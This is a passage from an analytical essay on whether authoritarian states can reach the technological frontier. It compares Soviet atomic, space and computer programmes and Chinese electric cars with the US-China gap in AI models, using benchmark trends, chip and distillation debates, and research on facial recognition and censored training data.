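Officials showed little interest until the White House announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme due to start in July 1957. Korolev used the announcement to win approval for a Soviet satellite. The plan was for a scientific laboratory weighing more than a ton, but some suppliers delivered parts late or to the wrong specifications, and the rocket's engines proved too weak for such a load.

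Korolev was afraid that the Americans would launch first, so he proposed a much simpler satellite that his own bureau could build with help from only two outside organisations. It was a metal sphere weighing 83.6 kilograms, most of it batteries, with two radio transmitters. The first three R-7 launches failed, and the fourth succeeded in August 1957. Members of the launch commission still resisted using a rocket for the satellite. Korolev suggested letting the party leadership decide whether the Soviet Union should be first. Nobody wanted the blame for a wrong decision, and the commission gave way. The satellite went into orbit on 4 October.

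Free science at home was hardly necessary for any of this. Physicists had understood orbits for centuries, and Soviet engineers had studied captured German rockets after the war. The hard part was building a large enough rocket, and the government paid for that because it wanted the missile.

The Soviet lead was also small. Siddiqi notes that the United States could have launched a satellite by early 1957 if not for institutional and political obstacles. It launched one at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, and the satellite's instruments led to the discovery of Earth's radiation belts. The Soviet Union did not launch its own large scientific satellite until May. Sputnik refutes the strong version of the argument in the case of satellites, but the Soviet Union launched first partly because it left most of the science out of Sputnik.

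### Soviet computers

Computing is the best Soviet evidence for the premise, because the Soviet Union began well and then fell further and further behind. Sergei Lebedev's team completed the country's first electronic computer in Kiev in 1951 and a much faster one in Moscow soon after. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* describes several separate schools of design in Russia and Ukraine. One group built Setun, a computer that used three-valued digits instead of ones and zeros.

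Ideology did some early damage. In the early 1950s, party critics condemned cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". According to Holloway, mathematicians from the bomb project helped rehabilitate it within a few years, so this episode cannot explain why the Soviet Union lagged decades later.

By the mid-1960s the main problem with Soviet computers was that a program written for one model would not run on another, and users had to write most of their own software. In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet planners wanted a similar family, which they called Ryad.

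In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary project, explains the decision to copy IBM. Each design team was defending its own machine, and nobody in the country was seriously trying to write the system software that a modern computer needed. Copying IBM's design exactly would let Soviet users run IBM's programs. British and German companies offered licences for similar machines, but the government did not provide the foreign currency in time. Soviet bookshops also already sold translated IBM manuals. The final decision came at the end of 1969.

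Levin also recalls that hardly any Soviet organisation could name a problem of its own that urgently required a computer. In the United States, banks, airlines and factories bought computers to save money, and they switched suppliers if a machine broke down too often. A Soviet factory manager had much less reason to save money and no other supplier to switch to.

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) found the copying programme at least three years behind schedule. It compared the two industries:

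| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Computers produced in 1972 | about 1,300 | more than 20,000 |
| Computers in use | about 8,500 | more than 100,000 |
| Time between failures | 20 hours for a common model | several hundred hours |
| Cost of developing the new family | $13.8 billion | $5 billion |

The Soviet cost is a 1967 estimate by a Soviet official, converted at an exchange rate that overvalued the rouble, so the true difference from IBM's cost was probably smaller. Copying the System/360 might still have cost more than inventing it. Soviet factories could not make enough integrated circuits or magnetic disks, and IBM's designs were of limited use without these parts.

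The Soviet computer industry lacked reliable parts, printers, disk drives, repair services and software for thousands of ordinary users. These were bigger weaknesses than speed. By the CIA's figures, the BESM-6, a Soviet design of the 1960s, could add two numbers faster than four of the six planned Ryad models.

Copying is also a poor way to keep up with a target that moves. Suppose that the leader brings out a new generation every five years, and that a copier takes seven years to reproduce each one and can work on only one at a time:

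lag = copying time + number of later generations × (copying time − time between generations)

A country that copies foreign technology can fall further behind each time. It might be seven years behind with the first generation, nine with the second and eleven with the third. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) described this kind of decline in computing. It estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s, and forecast that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, a lag of about fifteen years.

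Soviet industry was already behind when the government decided to copy IBM's computers, and its own designers had not solved the software problem, although people often blame the lag on that decision. Copying probably did make it harder to catch up later, because it committed the country to IBM's way of building computers. Holloway describes a wider habit among Soviet officials, who seldom supported an original idea until someone showed that the West was working on something similar. This habit did little harm when the goal was to reproduce the American bomb, but it meant that Soviet computer designers could never get ahead.

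There is also some evidence that the party resisted a disruptive technology, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect. Soviet authorities rejected specialists' proposals for nationwide computer networks in the 1960s and 1970s. In December 1969 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told a closed party meeting that information systems were only an aid and that administration was a political matter. But the party wanted computers for planning and weapons, and spent heavily on them. Central planning, poor components and a Western embargo on advanced equipment explain more of the lag than fear of computers does, and a lack of academic freedom explains even less.

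### Chinese batteries and electric cars

Chinese companies now lead the electric car industry, a fast-moving industry with millions of private buyers. Soviet companies never led an industry like this. According to the International Energy Agency, China built more than 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024 and makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold about 2.26 million fully electric cars, while Tesla, the previous leader, sold about 1.64 million.

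Very little of the basic science behind lithium-ion batteries was Chinese. Researchers in the United States, Britain and Japan shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing them, and Japan's Sony began selling them in 1991. The cheaper iron phosphate type that many Chinese cars use came from a laboratory at the University of Texas in the 1990s. Chinese companies learned to make these batteries cheaply and then improved them until foreign firms wanted their help. In 2023 Ford announced that it would use technology from CATL, the largest Chinese battery maker, in a new American factory. In July 2025 the Chinese government restricted exports of some battery-making technology.

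A defender of the premise can reply that this is what Japan did with cars and televisions before it missed the move to software. Acemoglu made a similar point about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in a column for the Taipei Times (2025). He thought DeepSeek had combined American methods more effectively than American companies had, and that it was not yet clear whether Chinese firms could invent important methods of their own.

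This may be a fair judgement of Chinese originality, but accepting it undermines much of the premise that frontier technology needs free science at home. A battery is at the frontier if nobody can make a better one, whoever discovered the chemistry. A country that can take the lead by improving other people's discoveries does not need to make those discoveries at home.

Frey's better answer is that China's most dynamic industries are not centrally run. BYD and CATL are private companies with many domestic competitors. The Asian Century Institute's *Technology, Innovation, And The Fate Of Nations* (2026), a review of Frey's book, explains that Chinese provinces and counties tried different policies and competed with each other while Beijing rewarded successful officials. Electric cars fit this description well. In 2020, for example, the city of Hefei rescued the carmaker NIO.

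The dates fit Frey's argument less well. He thinks Beijing has been taking back control, so firms now have to spend money on political connections and officials chase crude targets such as patent counts. The review dates national industrial policy to about 2006 and describes later centralisation as a drag on growth. Yet China took the lead in electric cars during those years, with government support. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that support at about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. Some of the money was surely wasted, but it created a large market in which private firms had to compete.

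State projects have also produced Chinese firsts. China launched the first satellite for quantum communication experiments in 2016, and in 2019 it made the first landing on the far side of the Moon. Like Sputnik, these projects had one customer and a clear goal. China does worse with some products that engineers cannot copy by taking one apart. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a Franco-American company, because making a competitive jet engine takes decades of experience with materials and manufacturing.

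### Why some projects succeeded

Four features help explain why the Soviet Union did well with the bomb and the satellite but badly with computers. The Chinese case shares two of these features with Soviet computing but turned out very differently, so it is a useful check on this explanation.

| Case | Goal | Source of demand | Speed of the target | What outsiders could copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
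| Soviet atomic bomb | One successful test | The state | Almost fixed | The design, but not the plutonium | Four years after the United States |
| Sputnik | One successful launch | The state, which wanted the missile | Fixed | German rockets, but no satellite | First by almost four months |
| Soviet computers | Reliable machines and software for thousands of users | Mostly planners and the armed forces | A new generation every few years | Designs and manuals, but not the skill to make parts | Seven years behind, and falling further back |
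| Chinese electric cars | Cars that millions of people will buy | Private buyers, with state subsidies | Fast | Battery chemistry and early designs | World leader |

Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic bomb project, did not understand physics or trust his physicists, but he could see whether the bomb exploded. No such test exists for a computer industry, whose success depends on whether thousands of users find the machines helpful. Soviet planners had no good way to learn this, while Chinese carmakers can tell from monthly sales whether customers want their cars. Competition for customers seems to have given China the feedback that central planning could not, and it did not require free elections or free universities.

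This makes the Soviet computer industry a poor guide to modern China. The industry's weakness is better evidence against planned economies than against authoritarian government, and few authoritarian governments still plan their economies as the Soviet Union did.

The four features do not reliably produce success. The race to land a person on the Moon had a single clear goal, a state customer and a fixed target, yet the Soviet Union lost. Its leading rocket designers competed for money and backed different plans, and the giant N1 rocket failed in all four of its test launches between 1969 and 1972. The United States won with a huge government programme, as it had with the atomic bomb, so dictatorships are not the only states that can concentrate money and engineers on one project.

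## How close authoritarian states are to the frontier in AI

China is the only authoritarian state whose companies compete with the leading American AI laboratories. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came third in the world on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost all of the top ten places. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth, as the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) notes in *Why Have American AI Models Pulled Ahead Again?*

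Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was among the most capable in the world when it came out, so the strong version of the argument, that repressive states can't reach the frontier, looks wrong for AI, as it was for satellites. The weak version, that they get there later, is more plausible, because no Chinese model has yet been the best in the world on the broadest measures. Researchers can also estimate the delay for AI, unlike for most earlier technologies.

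### From years to months

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead of China (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, changed many minds in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such models only four months earlier. After R1's release, American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, thinks China's lag fell from two or three years to two or three months (China Daily, 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*).

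The research organisation Epoch AI publishes data that make it possible to check such estimates. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, on which the American models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 130 and 150 by definition. Since September 2024 the best score in the world has risen by about 14 points a year. A score can therefore be turned into a delay:

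gap in months = 12 × (trend score on the release date − model's score) / 14

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3, which was 6.1 points below the trend on that date (163.4). The trend rises 14 points a year, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind. The margin of error in its own score gives a range of three to seven months.

The table applies the formula to the best Chinese model at five dates.

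| Model | Release | Score | Trend | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.3 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 144.8 | 149.6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 154.6 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 160.0 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 163.4 | 5 |

By this measure, the gap grew for more than a year after R1 and then shrank. The Soviet lag in computers, by contrast, grew with each generation of machines.

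The two-month lag estimated for R1 may be too short. It is measured against a smooth trend, but companies release models in jumps, so there are other ways to measure it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes two, which count the time since the release of the next stronger or next weaker frontier model. For R1, the next stronger model was OpenAI's o1, released about one month earlier, and the next weaker was o1-mini, released about four months earlier. Scaling01 prefers the trend estimate, which falls between the two.

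Most other estimates are longer than two months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the United States had developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The formula above gives nine months for the same model.

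### Bloomberg's record-low gaps

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, measures the AI gap between the US and China as the percentage difference between their best benchmark scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this gap averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. It reached 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

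Ifeng's *US Lead Over China in AI Falls to 3%, a Record Low* (2026) gives the scores behind the last figure. On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4:

(83.4 − 81.1) / 83.4 = 2.8%

A small difference in scores can mean a larger difference in ability. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100, 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic's lost. If the remaining questions are the hardest, gaining a few more points could take many months of work. V4.1 Flash also ranked only sixth, and Bloomberg's analyst, Robert Lea, warned that such rankings change.

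Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used a similar comparison and found that the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7% in March. A month later, the best Chinese model was about eight months behind on Epoch's scale. Both figures can be right, because a percentage does not show how long a laboratory will need to close the gap. The estimates in months are therefore more useful for testing the weak version.

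### The revised Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis changes its index as models improve, because the best models end up with similar scores on old tests. The table gives index scores at three dates in 2026. The September figures come from an announcement reproduced in The Code, a technology newsletter, and the latest come from Qi.

| Date | Version of the index | Top American score | Leading Chinese score | Difference |
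|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | before 4.3 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
| September | 4.3 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 44 (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) | 9 |
| Early December | 5.0.2 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 18 |

New tests lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 60 to 50 and Kimi K3's from 57 to 44 between July and September, although neither model had become worse. The change in tests alone doubled the gap between the two models from 3 points to 6, so the scores don't show that the American lead grew sixfold in five months.

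The largest revision, version 5.0, came in late October, and scores from before and after it are not comparable. The AI researcher Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, saved the old scores on 24 October, added the new ones on 1 November, and stores the two sets separately. Qi reports that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the previous version.

The new index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one of its nine tests, models must carry out business projects that would last several weeks, using thousands of files. In another, they must change real open-source software, and a model scores zero if it fails any essential check. Qi thinks these tests are fairer than the old ones because they measure whether a model can work alone on a long task. Some of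 the questions are also secret, so a company cannot train its model on them.

The index might disadvantage Chinese models in other ways. Its tests are mostly in English, and the AI judges that mark the business projects are all American. But those projects make up only 15% of the total, and computer programs check the results for at least 40%. Biased judges are therefore unlikely to explain an 18-point difference.

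The wider gap probably reflects harder tests and real American progress since September. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That would be close to the April 2026 lag and much shorter than the three years some experts estimated in 2022.

### Uneven skills and unreleased models

An average can also hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government evaluators had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a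 test with 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study by Britain's AISI, found that two Chinese models performed about as well at hacking as American models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Both Chinese models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them.

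All these comparisons cover models that evaluators can test, and American companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves for months. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, counted less than two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6. It raised the estimate to about six months because Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in February 2026, while Moonshot had probably finished its own only a couple of weeks before release. In general:

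true gap = gap between released models + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Suppose the public gap is five months, an American company holds its model back for four months before release, and a Chinese company holds its model back for two weeks. The true gap is then eight and a half months. Nobody outside the companies knows the real delays, but the true gap is probably larger than the public one.

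### Chinese inventions that others adopted

Chinese laboratories have built on American work. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017, and OpenAI first showed that reasoning models work. But laboratories elsewhere have also adopted Chinese methods, so a lag of a few months does not necessarily mean that Chinese laboratories merely copy American work quickly.

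In 2021 researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published rotary position embedding. A transformer needs a way to keep track of word order. Their method represents each word as a list of numbers and rotates it by an angle that depends on the word's position. When the model compares two words, the result depends on the difference between their angles, which reflects how far apart the words are. Google used the method in PaLM and Meta used it in Llama, and it became standard in open-weight models.

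DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation in 2024. It is a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, which means training a model by rewarding good answers. Older methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how well the first one should be doing. DeepSeek's method has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with each other:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group

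If one of four answers to a maths problem is right and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely. The French company Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle have both used this training method.

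In 2024 DeepSeek also introduced multi-head latent attention, which saves memory. A language model stores information about every earlier word in a conversation, and for long documents this can fill a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version, and DeepSeek reported that its new model needed 93% less memory for this than its previous one. Mistral later followed DeepSeek's design closely in Mistral Large 3.

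More recently, Moonshot changed how information passes between a model's layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, but with Moonshot's Attention Residuals, a layer can give different weights to different groups of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, this method needed 20% less training compute to match a standard model's performance, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It is too early to tell how widely other laboratories will use it.

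These are real inventions, but each improves an existing kind of model, and most of them save compute or memory. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own. The record fits Frey's view that centralised states are better at catching up than at exploring, although private Chinese companies did most of this work. It also supports the modest form of the second premise, since a country without strong AI researchers could not have produced these methods or kept up so closely.

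Secrecy makes Chinese and American AI research harder to compare. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish few of theirs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many inventions American companies have kept secret or how many Chinese ideas they have adopted.

### Chips and money

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

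Chinese laboratories have used their compute efficiently. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, and that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but if it is roughly right, Moonshot achieved nearly the same score four months later with less than a hundredth of the training compute. Some of the pressure to be efficient probably came from the export controls.

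China is also replacing foreign chips. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. LongCat became one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though that shows popularity more than ability. JRJ's *Gap Between Top Chinese and US AI Narrows to 3%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg partly credited China's progress to researchers who adapt models to Chinese hardware, and that the progress has raised doubts about whether the controls work. But Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research institute, told China Daily that developers spend more time moving models between domestic chips because the chips often use different software systems.

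The chip shortage may matter more now than it did in 2025. Companies train models for long tasks by letting them attempt the tasks many times in simulated software environments and rewarding the successes, which takes a great deal of compute. If chips are the main constraint, Chinese models should be weakest at long tasks, and the results on the new Intelligence Index fit this. A better test would come if a Chinese laboratory gained access to a much larger supply of advanced chips. If it still trailed by the same number of months after a generation or two of models, something else would be holding it back.

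Money is hard to separate from compute because companies spend so much of it on chips. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States. Chinese companies compete in a market with more than 1,100 language models and very low prices, and Lea thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030. Yet money cannot be the only thing that matters, at least within China, because the start-up Moonshot slightly outscored Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies, on Epoch's index in the summer of 2026.

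### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A strong model can produce millions of worked examples that include how to find a fault in a program and test the repair, steps that finished programs show little of.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this secretly. It said they used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). In September, Anthropic described similar activity on a larger scale. Qi points out that these are Anthropic's own findings and that the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. Ifeng calls the accusations groundless.

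The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went further in July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that he said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. But Kimi K3 came out only five weeks after Claude Fable 5, which left little time to train on its outputs, so they can hardly explain most of what Kimi K3 can do. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* similarly judges that distillation is clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story", and adds that Kimi K3's score was right on the earlier trend for Chinese models.

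The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the poor hacking results as support for the accusation that Moonshot copied American models. The public versions of those models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a company that copied them would collect few examples of hacking, which may explain the results. Moonshot may also have chosen not to train its model for hacking.

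OpenAI and Anthropic now try harder to block distillation, so if Chinese laboratories depended on it heavily, their progress should slow within a generation of models, particularly at long tasks. The gap has widened since September, which might be the start of that slowdown, but a chip shortage would produce the same pattern. Researchers could identify the cause by comparing Chinese laboratories that have plenty of chips with ones that have few. A block on distillation should slow both groups, while a chip shortage should mainly slow the laboratories with few chips.

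American companies also use their own models to speed up their research. Qi cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably largely for this reason. If this is the main cause, the gap in months should keep growing even if Chinese access to chips and foreign models stays the same.

### Political institutions

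China's political system changed little between January 2025 and July 2026, while the gap on Epoch's index grew from two months to eight and then fell to five. Political institutions therefore cannot easily explain these swings, but they could explain why some gap has always remained, for example if censorship makes models worse or talented researchers prefer to live elsewhere.

Political freedom does not seem to be enough to reach the frontier. In April 2026 Mistral, the leading French AI company, released a model about 15 months behind the trend by the formula above, almost twice the lag of Kimi K2.6. France is a democracy and can buy American chips, but Mistral has far less money than its American rivals.

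For part of 2026, the gap between two American companies and everyone else mattered more than the gap between political systems. In Epoch's figures to mid-August, only Anthropic and OpenAI had released models that scored higher than Kimi K3. Google, Meta and xAI had not, although they had American institutions, plenty of money and no export controls to overcome. The margins of error overlap, however, and by September a newer Meta model was ahead of Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index.

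The best test of whether political institutions affect AI progress would compare Chinese and American laboratories with similar chips, money and access to foreign models. If a gap remained, politics would be a more likely cause. This comparison is impossible for now because American export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to chips. Compute seems the most likely main cause of the current gap, but the evidence does not rule out a smaller effect of politics.

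### The Gulf states and Russia

The United Arab Emirates has tried hardest of the other authoritarian states. In September 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B, an open-weight model that scored about the same as Meta's Llama 2 on Epoch's index and 14 points below GPT-4, which was six months older. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on top of one of Alibaba's models, although a later version used a model the university had trained itself.

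The Emirates' larger role is hosting models developed elsewhere. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42 announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. The same month, Saudi Arabia set up its own state-backed AI company, Humain, which develops Arabic-language models and is building large data centres. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. Both countries have money and energy, but they still depend on American permission and foreign technology.

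Russia has good mathematicians and two capable AI developers, the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex. But it lost many technology workers after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Western sanctions restrict its access to chips. Yandex started from the weights of an Alibaba model when it trained YandexGPT 5 Pro in 2025. Epoch's index lists no Russian or Saudi model, though Epoch may not have tested any.

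The case that authoritarian states can succeed in AI therefore rests almost entirely on China, and one country is too little evidence to judge how authoritarian rule usually affects AI. No other dictatorship comes close to China's combination of 1.4 billion people, a huge number of engineers and dozens of competing AI companies. Smaller dictatorships can still benefit from China's success by downloading and adapting open-weight Chinese models, as Yandex did in Russia.

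## Whether political control helps or hinders AI development

China's AI companies have come within months of the American frontier under one-party rule, but that alone does not show whether their government helped or hindered them. An authoritarian government can buy AI systems and share data that many democracies would keep private. It can also censor the text used to train models, restrict the models' output, and frighten the people who build them. The best evidence that political control helps comes from facial recognition, where the Chinese police are a major customer.

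### Police contracts and facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. It used news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, along with government purchasing records and the software registered by 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

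When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Local conditions such as a growing economy might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues made a second estimate using only unrest that the weather helped to predict. It was higher, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

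The purchases also seem to have reduced later unrest. With everything measured in standard deviations, the main estimate is:

effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × facial recognition the police already had

The effect of the weather is 0.92 in an area with average police purchases and 0.69, a quarter less, in an area one standard deviation above average. Facial recognition in public hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, so the result does not simply reflect local governments' liking for new technology. But the margin of error is wide, and two of the four versions of the estimate are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

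Companies also released more software. In the two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company released about 10 more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. The increase was about ten products larger for companies with police contracts than for companies with contracts from other public bodies in areas with similar unrest. Adjusting for company and contract size reduces this difference to about four products, which could be due to chance. However, the difference is statistically significant in estimates that use weather to predict unrest.

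The same companies became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. This is surprising because only about 1% of companies with such contracts had ever exported. The export estimate gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so it may mainly describe a few large corporate groups.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) suggest in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* that data explains part of the gain. They compared police contracts in areas with many surveillance cameras and areas with few. Contracts in the areas with many cameras led to about two more commercial products over three years. A company can train an algorithm on police video and then use what it has learned to recognise customers in a shop. This benefit evidently outweighed any loss from moving engineers from commercial products to police work.

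Counts of registered software are a poor measure of quality, and *AI-tocracy* describes most of these products as small inventions. But the industry was clearly at the frontier, because Chinese companies held the top four places in an accuracy ranking run by an American government agency.

### From faces to general-purpose models

These results probably do not carry over to general-purpose AI. A facial-recognition company needs video of many faces from different angles, which the police have and private companies mostly lack. Language models are trained mainly on text and code, and the police have no comparable store of either. The leading Chinese language models did not come from the facial-recognition industry. Moonshot, for example, started as a chatbot company.

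Surveillance work also has drawbacks. In October 2019 the American government put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, three leading Chinese facial-recognition companies, on a trade blacklist over the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues could not check whether the boom in facial recognition took money and researchers away from other kinds of AI. They do not argue that repression is the main reason for China's success.

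The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* makes a broader case, based on the United Arab Emirates. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and a state research centre built its Falcon models. The national security adviser chairs the AI company G42, which a state investment fund backs. Companies have been able to train models on anonymised hospital records, while European and American companies face privacy rules and copyright lawsuits. A few officials can therefore bring together money, electricity and data without persuading a legislature. The article concludes that democracies cannot copy this approach.

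Fast decisions helped the Emirates enter the field, but did not take Falcon to the frontier. Companies in democracies can also move quickly. In 2024 the American company xAI took 122 days to build a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips. The Strategist also saw the Emirates' easy access to American chips as an advantage over China, but that access now depends on permission from Washington. Wealth and cheap energy explain most of what the Emirates have achieved, and a democracy can have both, as Norway does.

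### The Digital Dictator's Dilemma

Repression can also degrade the data used to train AI. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people who fear punishment hide what they think, so their posts contain few examples of real dissent. A censorship system trained on those posts does not learn to recognise dissent, so it fails when people speak out. Greater repression therefore leaves a government's AI able to learn less about its people. Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an earlier version of the paper.

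*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an experiment in which Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater, and its accuracy fell most in a crisis. Training it on additional censored posts barely helped, but training it on posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which was uncensored, helped a lot. A dictatorship can therefore partly escape this problem by using data from freer countries, although people who post abroad may not talk as people in China would if they were free to.

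*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a problem that better data can reduce but not remove. Officials who use AI to predict trouble must decide how suspicious a post has to look before they act. Suppose 100 posts in a million call for a protest, and the system catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of harmless posts. It will flag 99 real calls to protest and about 10,000 harmless posts. If officials act on every flag, they anger thousands of people who had done nothing, though a stricter test would miss more of the real calls. Banks face the same trade-off when they look for fraud, but their customers can complain. Farrell thinks such errors last longer in dictatorships because fewer people are free to point them out.

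Yang's results are compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduced unrest, because people can hide their opinions much more easily than their faces. Yang's results also concern AI as a tool of repression more than AI development in general. A company that wants its model to write software, for example, can train it on code from all over the world.

But language models absorb some propaganda. Yang (2024) points out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than 90% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so most Chinese text comes from a censored internet. Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, has more than 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million.

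American companies also train on censored Chinese text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. After the researchers trained a Llama 2 model on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, nearly 80% of its answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original model's. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe a two-way exchange in which democracies take in censored text and dictatorships take in uncensored text. Censorship of training text therefore gives American developers little advantage over Chinese ones.

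### China's rules for chatbots

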